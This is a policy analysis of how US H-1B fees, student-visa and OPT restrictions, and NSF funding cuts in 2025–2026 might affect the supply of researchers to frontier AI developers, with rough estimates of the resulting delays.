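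The Labor Department may soon raise the wage levels. Its March 2026 proposal would move the top level from the 67th to the 88th percentile of local wages for the occupation, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes*. A final version went to the White House for review in November. Fewer companies would then qualify for four lottery entries, which would help any AI developer that pays above the new threshold.

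### What employers did

Registrations fell 38%, from 343,981 for fiscal 2026 to 211,600 for fiscal 2027. The 2027 total is 62% of the previous year's, which is within Penn Wharton's range, but the study doesn't forecast registrations. The fee also wasn't the only cause of the drop. Registrations had already fallen 27% the year before, as USCIS acted against multiple registrations, and the weighted lottery gave companies less reason to register low-paid workers.

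Outsourcing firms cut their H-1B registrations most sharply. The September 2026 proclamation reported that registrations by the largest IT staffing and outsourcing firms had dropped from 24,946 to 2,055. If those figures cover the same two years as the total, these firms account for about a sixth of the overall fall.

Companies still filled all 85,000 places, according to Legit.ng's *US fills all 85,000 slots allocated to 1 visa type for foreigners*. There was one place for every four registrations before the fee and two for every five afterwards. The true odds are somewhat better, since some selected registrations never lead to a petition. A frontier developer that registered a foreign graduate in the United States paid no fee and had better odds than before, so the policies of 2025 made that kind of hire easier.

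### H-1B applications at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known figures on AI companies come from Munis's article in Fortune, which compared the number of certified applications in the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. OpenAI's more than tripled, and Anthropic's rose from roughly 10 to nearly 60. Nvidia's rose by 19% to about 765.

The figures can't confirm the headline's claim that the companies were "paying up". The Labor Department certifies an application before the employer files its petition with USCIS, so certification doesn't mean that the worker received a visa or even that the company filed the petition. The count also includes promotions and transfers, and employers owe no fee when someone already in the country changes jobs. Some of Anthropic's applications, for example, could be for people it hired from Google.

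Both companies were also growing so fast that they would probably have filed more applications under any policy. Still, the figures show that the fee did not make them stop seeking H-1B workers.

Applications from Google, Amazon and Microsoft fell steeply over the same period, while Meta's fell slightly. Fortune contrasts these "Big Tech" companies with the frontier AI companies, but Google and Meta also build frontier models. The counts cover each company as a whole, so a decline at Google might reflect fewer hires in advertising or cloud sales rather than in AI research.

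Suppose Anthropic had paid the fee on every one of its applications. At 60 applications, the bill would have been

**60 × $100,000 = $6 million**

for the quarter, or $24 million for a year at the same pace. That is 0.27% of the $9 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic had reached by the end of 2025. If the company took the money out of a compute budget of that size, it would fall behind by about 15 hours if compute grows 5× a year, or 25 hours if it grows 2.5×. The true cost must have been much lower, because many of the applications were probably exempt.

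### Hiring abroad, and the harm to startups

Britta Glennon, a Wharton economist who studies immigration, argues that visa limits don't achieve what the administration wants. She told Fortune that multinational companies that can't get H-1B visas become much more likely to open foreign offices or add staff at existing ones. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, can employ an engineer in Canada or India.

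Startups rarely have that option. Glennon pointed to research finding that startups that fail to get the H-1B workers they want are less likely to obtain patents or reach a successful sale or stock-market listing. A Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study, which Munis cites, found that companies that won the lottery between 2020 and 2023 had higher employment and revenue and were more likely to survive.

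This kind of evidence is unusually strong because the visa lottery is random. Later differences between companies that got their workers and companies that didn't are probably due to the visas.

But a fee affects companies differently from losing a lottery. Under the old system, an AI startup that would have paid $1 million for a researcher had the same chance of a visa as an outsourcing firm that valued its worker at $10,000. A fee lets the startup outbid the outsourcing firm if it has the cash. Sam Altman of OpenAI seems to have meant something like this when he said that aligning financial incentives "seems good" to him. The research is therefore most relevant to startups that can't raise $100,000 for one employee, and many can't. DHS estimates that its own proposal would have a significant economic impact on 11,051 small businesses, or 76% of the small organisations it analysed.

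Like the multinationals Glennon studied, frontier developers can employ researchers in foreign offices. But some work is harder across the eight-hour time difference between London and California, and researchers abroad may miss the informal conversations that spread ideas between teams. Nobody appears to have measured how much this hinders AI developers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded within the past eleven years. If the fee stops a new startup from hiring its first researchers, it could remove a future competitor at the frontier. That effect would take years to appear, and it would be small for AI startups that begin with hundreds of millions of dollars.

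### The case for the fee

The administration says that companies use the H-1B to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers, and that a high fee gives them a reason to hire at home. The collapse in registrations by outsourcing firms is the administration's best evidence that the fee changed behaviour, but it doesn't show that Americans got the jobs. Other employers took the places, and the outsourcing firms may have moved the work abroad.

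If employers save on wages, as the approach Penn Wharton takes from Borjas allows, the fee recovers part of that saving for the public. But in the study, the employers with the largest savings are the most willing to pay, so the fee keeps many of the workers whose wages are furthest below those of comparable Americans, which is why average pay falls in that version of the model. If H-1B workers earn as much as Americans, the fee raises average pay more effectively, but there is less underpayment to correct. The weighted lottery raises pay under both assumptions and costs employers nothing.

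The DHS proposal has a similar tension. The department estimates that employers will pay $74.9 billion over ten years. That matches 85,000 payments a year, discounted at 3%, so DHS seems to assume that companies will hire as many foreign workers as before. As Ricci pointed out, the government can't collect the full revenue and also claim that fewer companies will sponsor foreigners. Full revenue is consistent with the argument that employers should cover public costs, but not with the claim that the fee opens up jobs for Americans.

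Neither side's argument is mainly about frontier developers. The concern that employers will replace American programmers with cheaper ones applies to large IT departments, where many people can do the same job. Trump acknowledged a limit to this concern in November 2025, when he told Fox News that American workers lacked "certain talents".

### How much either fee could delay a frontier model

A frontier developer can easily afford the fee, so the larger risk is losing staff. In the model of Whitfill and his co-authors, halving the growth of a developer's staff slows its progress by about 5%. If the effect is proportional, losing a tenth of that growth would slow progress by about 1%, or some four days a year. The $100,000 fee probably had a much smaller effect, because frontier developers could pay it, hire graduates already in the country, recruit H-1B workers from other companies or use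 their foreign offices. The easier lottery may even have outweighed the fee's effect.

The model leaves out the loss of one exceptional person, but a company that badly wants such a person will pay the $100,000. The H-1B lottery, which existed long before 2025, is a bigger obstacle than the fee.

If the $103,265 fee became final, it would cost frontier developers more, because they could no longer avoid it by hiring graduates of American universities. But the fees for 240 new workers a year would total only about $25 million. Smaller companies would have a stronger reason to stop sponsoring graduates, and Glennon expects entry-level workers to disappear from the programme. She also expects some foreign students to choose other countries if they no longer see a realistic path to an H-1B. Frontier developers would then have fewer people to recruit several years later, partly because some companies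 could no longer afford to give these workers their first American jobs.

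## Other limits on foreign students and researchers

Many foreign researchers at American AI companies first came to the country as students, so limiting student visas can leave frontier developers with fewer people to hire several years later. The Trump administration has restricted student visas since spring 2025, and far fewer foreigners now start degrees at American universities. But most of the drop is in master's programmes, and the total number of foreign doctoral students has kept growing.

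### The measures and their status

Foreign students usually hold an F-1 visa. After a degree they can work in their field for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and graduates in science, technology, engineering and maths can add two more years. The administration has tried to restrict nearly every stage:

| Measure | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending students' legal status | Spring 2025 | The government restored many records after students sued |
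| Pause in student-visa interviews | Late May to June 2025 | Over, but applicants must now make their social media public |
| Plan to revoke Chinese students' visas | Announced May 2025 | No general revocation followed |
| Entry bans by nationality | June 2025, widened that December | Still restricting travel in autumn 2026 |
| Four-year limit on stays | Proposed August 2025, final July 2026 | Struck down on 16 November 2026, never in force |
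| Limits on internships during a degree | August 2026 | Blocked since 17 November 2026 |
| OPT fee of up to $100,000 | Proposed October 2026 | Not in force |

The government ended the legal status of thousands of students in 2025 and detained and deported many of them, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration proposes $70,000 fee for int'l students to work in US* (2026).

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. By August, Trump was talking about admitting 600,000 of them. The number of Chinese students fell by only 4% in the following academic year. Some states have added their own limits. Since August 2026, Indiana has required background checks on students from China, Russia and other countries who study computing or engineering at its public universities, according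 to Higher Ed Dive's *Major public universities report hits to international enrollment* (2026).

The June 2025 entry ban covered 12 countries fully and seven partly (WTOP, *U.S. International Student Enrollment Is Down*, 2025). It applied to Iran but not to China or India. The United States issued over 3,000 student visas to Iranians in 2024 and at least 90% fewer in 2025 (Alexander, *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025*, 2026).

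The four-year limit would have been a particular problem for doctoral students, who often need five years or more. Mondaq's *Court Postpones DHS Fixed-Term Admission Rule For F, J, And I Nonimmigrants* (2026) explains that they would have had to apply for an extension, which DHS could refuse with no internal appeal. The judge found that DHS had not properly weighed the costs or supported its claims about fraud and national security. DHS can appeal the ruling, but that alone would not revive the rule, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates Rule That Would Have Ended “Duration of Status”* (2026).

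### How much American AI depends on foreign graduates

People on temporary visas earned 58% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, while citizens and permanent residents earned 37%. These figures, from ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025), cover all of computing, not only AI.

Most foreign doctoral graduates stay in the United States. Jauregui-Volpe's *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering* reports that 73% of the visa holders who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 (32,650 of 44,450) lived in the country in 2023. The data come from *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025), by the NSF's statistics centre, NCSES, and predate all the measures in the table.

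If computing PhD graduates on visas stay at the same rate, and all citizens and permanent residents stay, former visa holders make up about 54% of the new computing PhD graduates who remain in the country.

Frontier developers don't publish where their researchers were born, so the closest figures come from conference papers. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top-tier researchers at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The sample includes university researchers, and a first degree is only a rough guide to where someone grew up.

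The National Foundation for American Policy, which favours more immigration, found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of the 43 American companies on Forbes' 2023 list of top AI startups. Most of those companies don't build frontier models, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had at least one founder born abroad.

### From a doctorate to a job at an AI developer

Consider a student from India who won a place on an American computing doctorate for autumn 2025:

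1. **Summer 2025.** The student applies for an F-1 visa and needs an interview at a US consulate. The pause in interviews came at the busiest time of year, and officials now also review applicants' social media.
2. **2025–2030.** The student works towards the doctorate. Losing legal status could end the degree at any point. The four-year limit would have forced the student to ask for more time in 2029.
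3. **Summers from about 2027.** The student does internships at AI companies, usually under Curricular Practical Training (CPT), a work permission for jobs that form part of a degree. The August 2026 limits would have ruled most of these out.
4. **2030.** The student graduates and joins a developer on OPT. Under the proposed rule, the university would first have to pay $70,000, and another $30,000 for the two-year extension.
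5. **2031–2033.** The developer enters the researcher in the H-1B lottery, where a six-figure fee may also apply, or tries another visa.

The CPT limits matter because developers often use internships to decide whom to hire. The new guidance allowed CPT only if the degree required it of every student, according to New University's *Courts strike down international students’ stay cap, pause CPT limits* (2026). Few computing doctorates have that requirement. The direct effect on developers was probably small, because the guidance was in force for about three months, mostly outside the summer internship season, and the University of California, Irvine let students continue in positions it had already approved.

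### What happened to visas and enrolment

The government issued student visas at close to the previous year's pace until May 2025, when it paused interviews, according to Test Ninjas' *New State Department data* (2026). The education association NAFSA reports that the number issued from May to August was 36% lower than a year earlier. Over all of 2025, the number fell by 23%.

The timing suggests that the pause and the new screening caused much of the fall, but visas were already getting harder for Indians to get. Hindustan Times' *Arrivals of Indian students in US on visa plunge by 39%* (2026) cites government data showing that consulates refused 36% of Indian applicants in the 2023 fiscal year, 53% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. August arrivals of Indian students fell by 20% in 2024, under Joe Biden, then by 45% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

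The number of foreigners starting at an American university fell from 277,118 to 228,123 in the 2025–26 academic year, as Nair (2026), in *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data*, reports. The data come from the Institute of International Education (IIE), which runs an annual census of foreign students. The picture differs greatly by degree:

| | 2025–26 | Autumn 2026 (preliminary) |
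|---|---|---|
| New foreign students | −18% | −15% |
| All foreign master's students | −22% | −15% |
| All foreign doctoral students | +3% | +6% |
| Graduates on OPT | +14% | −6% |

The 2025–26 column comes from Childs (2026), *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year*. The autumn 2026 changes in new students and OPT come from an IIE survey of 809 colleges, described in Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26*. The other two autumn 2026 changes come from DHS visa records, reported in Yeni Şafak's *New international student enrollment in US falls 15% this fall* (2026).

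If the survey is representative, the number of new foreign students has fallen in two years to about 30% below its 2024–25 level. Some students who missed autumn 2025 could have come later, since more than half of the colleges in Open Doors' *Fall Snapshot Key Findings 2025* (2025) let students defer to autumn 2026. But new enrolment fell again in autumn 2026, so deferrals cannot have made up the loss.

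Estimates of the decline differ. IIE found 13% fewer foreign graduate students in 2025–26, while the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from colleges, found a drop of 6% in autumn 2025 (Bloomberg's *Foreign Enrollment at US Colleges Sinks, First Time in Years* (2026)). The number of foreign master's students had already started to fall in 2024–25, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU), so the policies of 2025 can't explain the whole decline.

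These limits stopped some students who had already chosen an American university. The University of North Texas admitted about 2,700 master's students for autumn 2025 who were then unable to attend.

### New doctoral students and computing

The number of new foreign doctoral students is a better measure of the new policies' effect than the total number enrolled. The growing total is misleading because it includes people who started five or six years ago, as well as the unusually large intakes of 2022 and 2023.

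NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) shows that 9.9% fewer students, American and foreign combined, began full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health in autumn 2025. A New York Times analysis, summarised in MATR's *As Universities Cut Back Research New Ph.D. Enrollment in the Sciences Dropped* (2026), attributes most of the decline to foreign students.

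About 50,300 people began such doctorates in 2023, including 23,200 on temporary visas. If the 2024 intake was similar, a 9.9% drop means about 5,000 fewer people. Foreign students account for more than half of that drop but not all, so the foreign intake fell by roughly 11% to 21%.

Visa policy only partly explains that drop, because universities also offered fewer places as they lost research funding. MIT, for example, cut graduate admissions by about a fifth for autumn 2026, in line with its loss of federal money, according to The World's *International student enrollment at US colleges falls 3%* (2026).

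Computing departments had many more foreign applicants than places before the restrictions. In a group of doctoral programmes tracked by CRA, the association of North American computing departments, foreign applications rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025. These programmes had about 4.5 foreign applicants for every domestic one. Such a department can lose a third of its applicants and still fill its places, although the best applicants may be those with offers from Zurich or Toronto. It would have more trouble replacing a student who accepts a place in April and is refused a visa in July.

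Many of these programmes close applications in December or January, so most applicants for autumn 2025 applied before the new policies existed. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026) found that foreign applications for autumn 2026 fell in both doctoral and master's programmes.

Enrolment in computing has fallen sharply overall, but the available figures don't separate foreign students from Americans. Rembert, in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, reports these declines from preliminary Clearinghouse data:

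| | Autumn 2026 | Over two years | Implied for autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate computing | −12% | −18.4% | about −7% |
| Graduate computing | −10% | −27.1% | about −19% |

Rembert attributes the fall in computing enrolment to the weak job market for young programmers. That fits 2026, when undergraduate programmes, where most students are American, shrank at least as fast as graduate ones. In 2025, however, graduate enrolment fell more than twice as fast as undergraduate enrolment. A shortage of visas would produce that pattern, since graduate computing programmes rely much more on foreign students.

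### Whether researchers are leaving

Experienced AI researchers don't appear to have left in large numbers. In late 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace checked on 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. But most of that period came before the new policies, and people with established careers and families have more reason to stay than a 22-year-old has to come.

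The more alarming figures are usually opinions. In IIE's autumn 2026 survey, 95% of colleges said that students would probably consider other countries if the government limited OPT (The Korea Times, *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%*, 2026). The colleges were guessing, and they have a financial interest in keeping OPT. During the dispute over the four-year limit, commenters cited evidence that nearly half of current foreign students might not have enrolled under such a rule. People often say they would change their plans and then don't, so the true loss would probably have been smaller.

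### The proposed OPT fee

DHS's proposal would charge universities $70,000 the first time they recommend a student for OPT and $30,000 for each later recommendation. The public could comment on the rule until 9 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *DHS Proposes Significant New OPT Fees for F-1 Students* (2026). DHS expects that universities may pass the cost on to students or employers.

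A frontier developer could easily reimburse $100,000 for a researcher it wants. Reimbursing 240 graduates a year would cost $24 million, the same as in the H-1B example for Anthropic, where the delay was about a day at most. If the proposed H-1B fee also took effect, each graduate could cost the company $203,265 over several years.

The university has to pay before the graduate can start work, so it may refuse to recommend anyone whose employer won't pay in advance. That policy would rule out many jobs at small startups and nonprofit research groups, and would also affect graduates who are still looking for work.

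DHS has also warned that it may end OPT altogether if it can't charge the fee, according to Higher Ed Dive's *DHS proposes $70K fee for initial OPT participation and $30K for extensions*. That would do more damage than the fee, because OPT gives graduates time to try the H-1B lottery repeatedly. If each attempt has a 40% chance, roughly the odds in 2026, three attempts during OPT give a graduate

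**1 − 0.6³ = 78%**

Without OPT, most would get one attempt at the lottery before they had to leave or find another visa. Highly paid researchers have better odds, since the lottery now favours them, but they would still lose their second and third attempts.

DHS argues that OPT has become a source of cheap labour and that the fee would make universities more careful about whom they recommend. Financial Express' *DHS proposes up to $100,000 OPT fee* reports that a 2026 investigation found more than 10,000 students working for employers that DHS considers highly suspect. That is about 2% of the roughly 418,000 students with OPT authorisation in 2024, and a flat fee would also apply to the other 98%.

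The complaint about cheap labour has some basis, because employers generally don't pay Social Security and Medicare taxes on foreign students during their first five calendar years in the country. But someone who has just finished a long doctorate has often been in the country longer than that, so the tax advantage mainly applies to people with bachelor's and master's degrees, not the researchers that frontier developers compete for.

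### Other visas, other countries

An established AI researcher may not need OPT or an H-1B, because the O-1A visa is open to people with extraordinary ability in fields such as science and business. It has no annual limit or lottery, and the six-figure H-1B fees don't apply to it. The employer must show that an applicant without a major international award meets at least three of eight criteria, including original contributions of major significance, scholarly articles, reviewing other people's work and high pay. A researcher with several influential papers and an offer from OpenAI has a good chance of qualifying, but a new graduate with two little-known papers may not.

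The United States also lets people with extraordinary ability, or whose work is in the national interest, apply for green cards (permanent residence) without an employer's sponsorship. But the law limits how many green cards can go to people born in any one country, so researchers from India and China may wait for years and need a temporary visa in the meantime.

These routes work for people who have already proved themselves, while a student visa admits people before anyone knows how good they will be at research. An applicant with a bachelor's degree and no publications can't use the O-1A instead, so the O-1A does little to replace the students who never arrived.

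Those students can still become AI researchers elsewhere. In October 2025, China began offering a "K visa" for young scientists and engineers that doesn't require an employer's invitation, and the European Union set aside €500 million to attract researchers between 2025 and 2027. In IIE's latest survey, 60% of colleges named competition from other countries as a reason for lower foreign enrolment.

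If a student goes to Toronto instead of Stanford, the United States may lose a researcher, but frontier AI progress may not slow. Alex Krizhevsky did his prize-winning work on image recognition in Toronto, and Google then bought the company he had founded with his supervisor and another student. American developers can also hire graduates of European universities for their offices in cities such as London and Zurich. A student who goes to Beijing is less likely to end up at an American company, but could still help a Chinese developer advance the frontier.

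The loss is greater if the student receives worse training or gives up research. American universities have many of the leading AI groups and are close to the companies with the most computing power, so some students would probably accomplish less elsewhere.

### When developers would notice

The doctoral students who stayed away in autumn 2025 would have joined developers in about 2030. Master's degrees usually take two years or less, so developers could have fewer new engineers to choose from as early as 2027. The OPT fee could have an effect even sooner, because a final rule in early 2027 might affect that year's graduates.

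Having fewer master's students may even help developers hire the doctoral graduates who remain, because fewer people will enter the H-1B lottery from about 2027, which should improve the odds for everyone else.

To estimate the largest plausible effect of the smaller 2025 intake, suppose a developer hires all its new researchers straight from American doctoral programmes. Visa holders make up 54% of those hires, and their number falls by 21%, the top of the earlier range. If the developer can't replace them, it loses about 11% of its new hires. In Whitfill et al.'s model, this would slow progress by about 1%, or four days for each year the shortage lasts.

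Real developers also hire experienced people and recruit abroad, so the average effect should be smaller. It would begin around 2030, and by then AI systems may do much more of the research. But if one of the students who stayed away in 2025 would have made a discovery as important as Krizhevsky's, the loss could be far larger than four days.

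## Cuts to federal funding of academic science

American universities train many of the researchers frontier developers hire, and federal grants pay for much of that training. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Congress refused, but NSF has since made far fewer new grants than usual. This can have had little effect on frontier models yet, because an applicant whom a doctoral program turned away in 2026 would not have joined a company until about 2031.

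### What the White House requested and what Congress approved

For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the White House requested $3.9 billion for NSF, 57% less than in fiscal 2024. Congress approved $8.75 billion, less than 1% below the fiscal 2025 level. According to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026), both chambers passed the bill in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year.

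In April 2026 the White House asked for almost the same cut again. The figures below are from the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), except the 2026 fellowship figure, which is from the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026).

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF in total | $8.83 billion | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion |
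| Computing directorate | $933 million | undecided in April 2026 | $346 million |
| AI research across NSF | $965 million | undecided in April 2026 | $655 million |
| Graduate research fellowships | $433 million | $285 million | $247 million |

The computing directorate pays for part of the AI line. The line includes the National AI Research Institutes, university groups that typically receive up to $20 million each over five years. The 2027 request would continue them as part of just under $200 million for all NSF research centers.

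The clearest case of a cut that took effect is NSF's fellowships, which lost $148 million, or 34%, in fiscal 2026. A fellowship costs NSF about $53,000 a year, so that money would have supported about 2,800 students across all the sciences for a year.

Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. A House subcommittee approved $7 billion for NSF in April (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding*). The Senate's bill, released in November, would provide about $8.83 billion. The stopgap law now funding the government expires on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

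The White House also wanted to cut the 2026 budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, by 41%, but Congress kept it about level. WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) reports that NIH committed its money about six weeks later than usual in both 2025 and 2026. It spent its full budget in both years, but on fewer grants, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). For 2027, the White House has requested a smaller cut of about 13%.

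### Cancelled grants

The grant cancellations of 2025 attracted the most attention but probably matter least for AI. By May 2025, the administration had ended more than 1,600 active NSF grants worth about $1.5 billion, mainly for science education and diversity programmes, according to The Daily Climate's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets*.

Peter Brass, who used to direct NSF's programme in theoretical computer science, estimates in *Guest Post from Peter Brass, Former NSF Theory Director* (2026) that cancellations were much rarer outside the education and social science directorates, affecting about 2% of awards, and that NSF restored perhaps a third of those. This is one well-informed person's estimate, but it fits the kinds of grants the administration cancelled.

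Researchers who sued had mixed results. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let NIH stop paying about $783 million in cancelled grants while the case continued. It held, five to four, that claims for the money probably belonged in a specialised court that hears contract disputes with the government. Recovering a cancelled grant is therefore slower and less certain.

### Fewer new grants

According to AAU, NSF made an average of about 11,380 awards a year from fiscal 2021 to 2024, and about 8,650 in 2025. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the agency had made only 6,200 by mid-September 2026, two weeks before the end of the fiscal year. That is about 46% below the 2021–2024 average.

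The amount of money fell much less at first. Briefly's *Science*, summarising an analysis by the journal Science, puts NSF's total commitments in fiscal 2025 at about $8.17 billion, the same as in 2024. By mid-September 2026, NSF had committed $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion a year earlier. NSF can carry unspent money into the next year, so some of the missing grants may only be late.

One reason for the gap between grants and dollars is that NSF now pays for most grants in full at the start instead of in yearly instalments. Suppose an agency with a fixed budget makes only three-year grants and has been paying a third of each one every year. Two thirds of its budget goes to grants from earlier years. If it starts paying for new grants in full, the remaining third covers only a third of the usual number in the first year. The agency can afford two thirds of the usual number in the second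 year and all of them in the third.

The agency spends the same amount throughout, but the total number of grants it makes falls by one year's worth. The number of projects under way falls by a third in the second and third years and recovers by the fifth. NSF already paid for many grants up front, so its drop from this cause should be smaller. The drop is also temporary, unlike a budget cut.

NSF also moved $1 billion of its 2026 budget into a central account that its core programmes could not use, according to a Nature report relayed by 文 (2026) in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*. An anonymous employee said most of it was for a "Grand Research Challenges" programme in fields such as advanced materials and AI. According to Eos, other staff suspected that NSF was cutting programmes to pay for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative for independent research teams. If either account is right, some of the money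 could still go to AI research, though probably not to the people the core programmes would have funded.

The remaining causes are administrative. *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* reports that some NSF units learned their 2026 budgets only in mid-June, five months after Congress had approved the money. Grant Witness (2026), a group that tracks federal grants, found that NSF made no awards from 4 to 12 June. Widder (2026), who has long argued for larger NSF budgets, writes in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the agency has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025.

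NSF describes the change as a deliberate move towards longer and larger grants. One reasonable argument for such grants is that researchers with stable funding spend less time writing proposals. But the 2027 request would raise the average research grant only from $192,400 to $218,800 a year, while the share of research proposals that win funding would fall from 18% to 7%.

### The cap on overhead payments

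A research grant covers direct costs, such as a student's pay or a new server, and contributes to indirect costs, or overhead, such as buildings, electricity and administration. The university negotiates its overhead rate with the government. If the rate is 60%, a project with $100,000 of direct costs brings the university $160,000.

In February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay every university an indirect cost rate of 15%. At that rate, the same project would bring in $115,000, or 28% less. NSF announced a similar cap for new grants in May. Federal judges in Massachusetts struck down the NIH cap in April 2025 and the NSF cap in June, and an appeals court upheld the NIH ruling in January 2026.

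The Harvard Office of Federal Relations' *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) notes that the White House again asked for a 15% cap on overhead rates at NIH, despite the court orders and a ban from Congress. The White House budget office has also proposed a rule on federal grants in general, but the Senate's 2027 bill would make it difficult to use that rule to lower overhead rates.

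Universities therefore never had to absorb the full cut, but the threat may have made them more cautious. A department that fears losing a quarter of its grant income has reason to admit fewer doctoral students, since it may have to support each one for five years or more.

### Freezes at particular universities

The administration also stopped payments to individual universities, usually after accusing them of tolerating antisemitism or of breaking civil rights law. Three of the largest cases involved universities with strong AI groups:

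| University | Money affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | About $400 million, cancelled in March 2025 | The university settled in July 2025 and agreed to pay about $221 million |
| Harvard | More than $2.2 billion, frozen from April 2025 | A federal judge ruled the freeze illegal in September 2025, and the government appealed |
| UCLA | About $584 million, suspended in summer 2025 | A federal judge ordered most of the grants restored in August and September 2025 |

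Most of this money was for medicine and other fields far from AI, but the freezes also interrupted some computing research. A lab that stops paying a student for four months may lose that student even if its funding later resumes.

The practice continued in 2026. Scientific American's *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (2026) reports that NSF slowed payments to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale. In April, NSF suspended 18 grants at UC Berkeley, accusing the lead researchers of failing to disclose foreign funding. Berkeley is one of the main sources of AI researchers in California, but at least one of the suspended grants was for work on plant genetics.

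### Whether the administration protected AI research

The White House said its 2026 budget request kept AI and quantum research "at current levels", according to Michigan Public (2025). The National Science Foundation's total AI funding supports that claim, rising from $636 million in fiscal 2024 to $655 million in the request, according to its chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

But the request would have moved AI money away from computer scientists. It would have cut the computing directorate's AI budget from $342 million to $285 million, while raising biology's from $20 million to $50 million and the earth sciences' from $2 million to $24 million. Biologists mostly use AI to study biology, which is valuable but unlikely to improve frontier developers' models.

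The request would have cut the directorate's funding for computing research that NSF did not count as AI by about 90%, from about $647 million of its $989 million budget in 2024 to $62 million. (These figures are approximate because NSF's topics can overlap.) AI developers depend on some of that research, including work on chip design, networks and methods for running thousands of processors together. People who train in those fields also often end up at AI companies.

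For 2027, the White House again requested $655 million for AI at NSF. By then NSF's AI spending plan for 2025 had reached $965 million, so the request amounts to a 32% cut. Some of the rise in 2025 may have come from classifying more grants as AI, because the computing directorate's total budget did not grow that year. AI would still be cut less than NSF as a whole, whose budget the White House wants to reduce by 55%.

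Congress has not approved these requests, so the grants NSF actually makes are a better test, and there are some signs that they favour AI. The social science directorate had made only 84 new awards by August 2026, about 11% of its usual number, mainly in areas such as AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. But *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) found that awards in mathematics, which supplies much of the theory of machine learning, fell by more than 30%. The administration seems to have protected AI relative to other sciences, but not to have kept it at its 2025 level.

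### How a grant produces an AI researcher

An average NSF grant pays a professor about $192,000 a year for three years. After overhead, that might support one or two doctoral students. The students do much of the research, publish it and graduate after five or six years. Many then join companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that roughly 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

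NSF has an unusually large role in computing. According to the Computing Research Association's *Cuts to NSF and CISE Directorate Jeopardize American Leadership in Computing*, NSF's computing directorate provides nearly 80% of federal support for basic computing research at universities. In science and engineering as a whole, NSF supports only about 4% of graduate students. The 2027 budget request would reduce the number of graduate students NSF pays across all fields from 40,200 to 13,000.

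Universities usually decide in spring how many doctoral students to admit for autumn. The drop in new grants in fiscal 2025 could therefore first affect the students who started in autumn 2026, most of whom will graduate in 2031 or 2032. Doctoral intake had already fallen by about a tenth in autumn 2025, partly because of visa problems, so the grant cuts and visa policy reduce the same supply of researchers.

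### A method that reached Meta's models in nine months

Academic research also produces methods that companies can use for free. One example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao published with four colleagues in May 2022, while he was a doctoral student at Stanford. Their paper acknowledges grants from NSF and NIH, along with money from defence agencies and companies.

In a step called attention, a language model compares each word in a text with the others. The usual method wrote a huge table of these comparisons to the chip's main memory and then read it back, which took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention gets mathematically the same result without ever storing the whole table, by splitting it into blocks small enough for the chip's much faster internal memory.

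Dao and his colleagues trained one standard language model 15% faster than the previous record, and sped up the training of some others by much more. In February 2023, nine months after the FlashAttention paper, Meta published its LLaMA models and credited FlashAttention for part of the code that trained them.

By the delay formula, a 15% gain in speed saves 32 days if compute grows 5× a year, or 56 days if it grows 2.5×. That is roughly as much time as a developer would lose to CCIA's 25% tariff on chips and servers. Without the paper, developers might have been a month or two behind until somebody else found the same method.

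Somebody else probably would have found the paper's method fairly soon. Two Google researchers, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, had published a related way to save memory in December 2021. The paper therefore put frontier development ahead by a month or two of progress, and only until someone else would have found the method.

Other ideas take far longer to become useful. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, at the University of Massachusetts around 1980. The US Air Force funded their early work, and NSF later supported Barto's lab. About forty years later, OpenAI used a descendant of their methods to train ChatGPT. Cuts made in 2025 could therefore deprive AI developers of a useful method in 2027 or in 2065.

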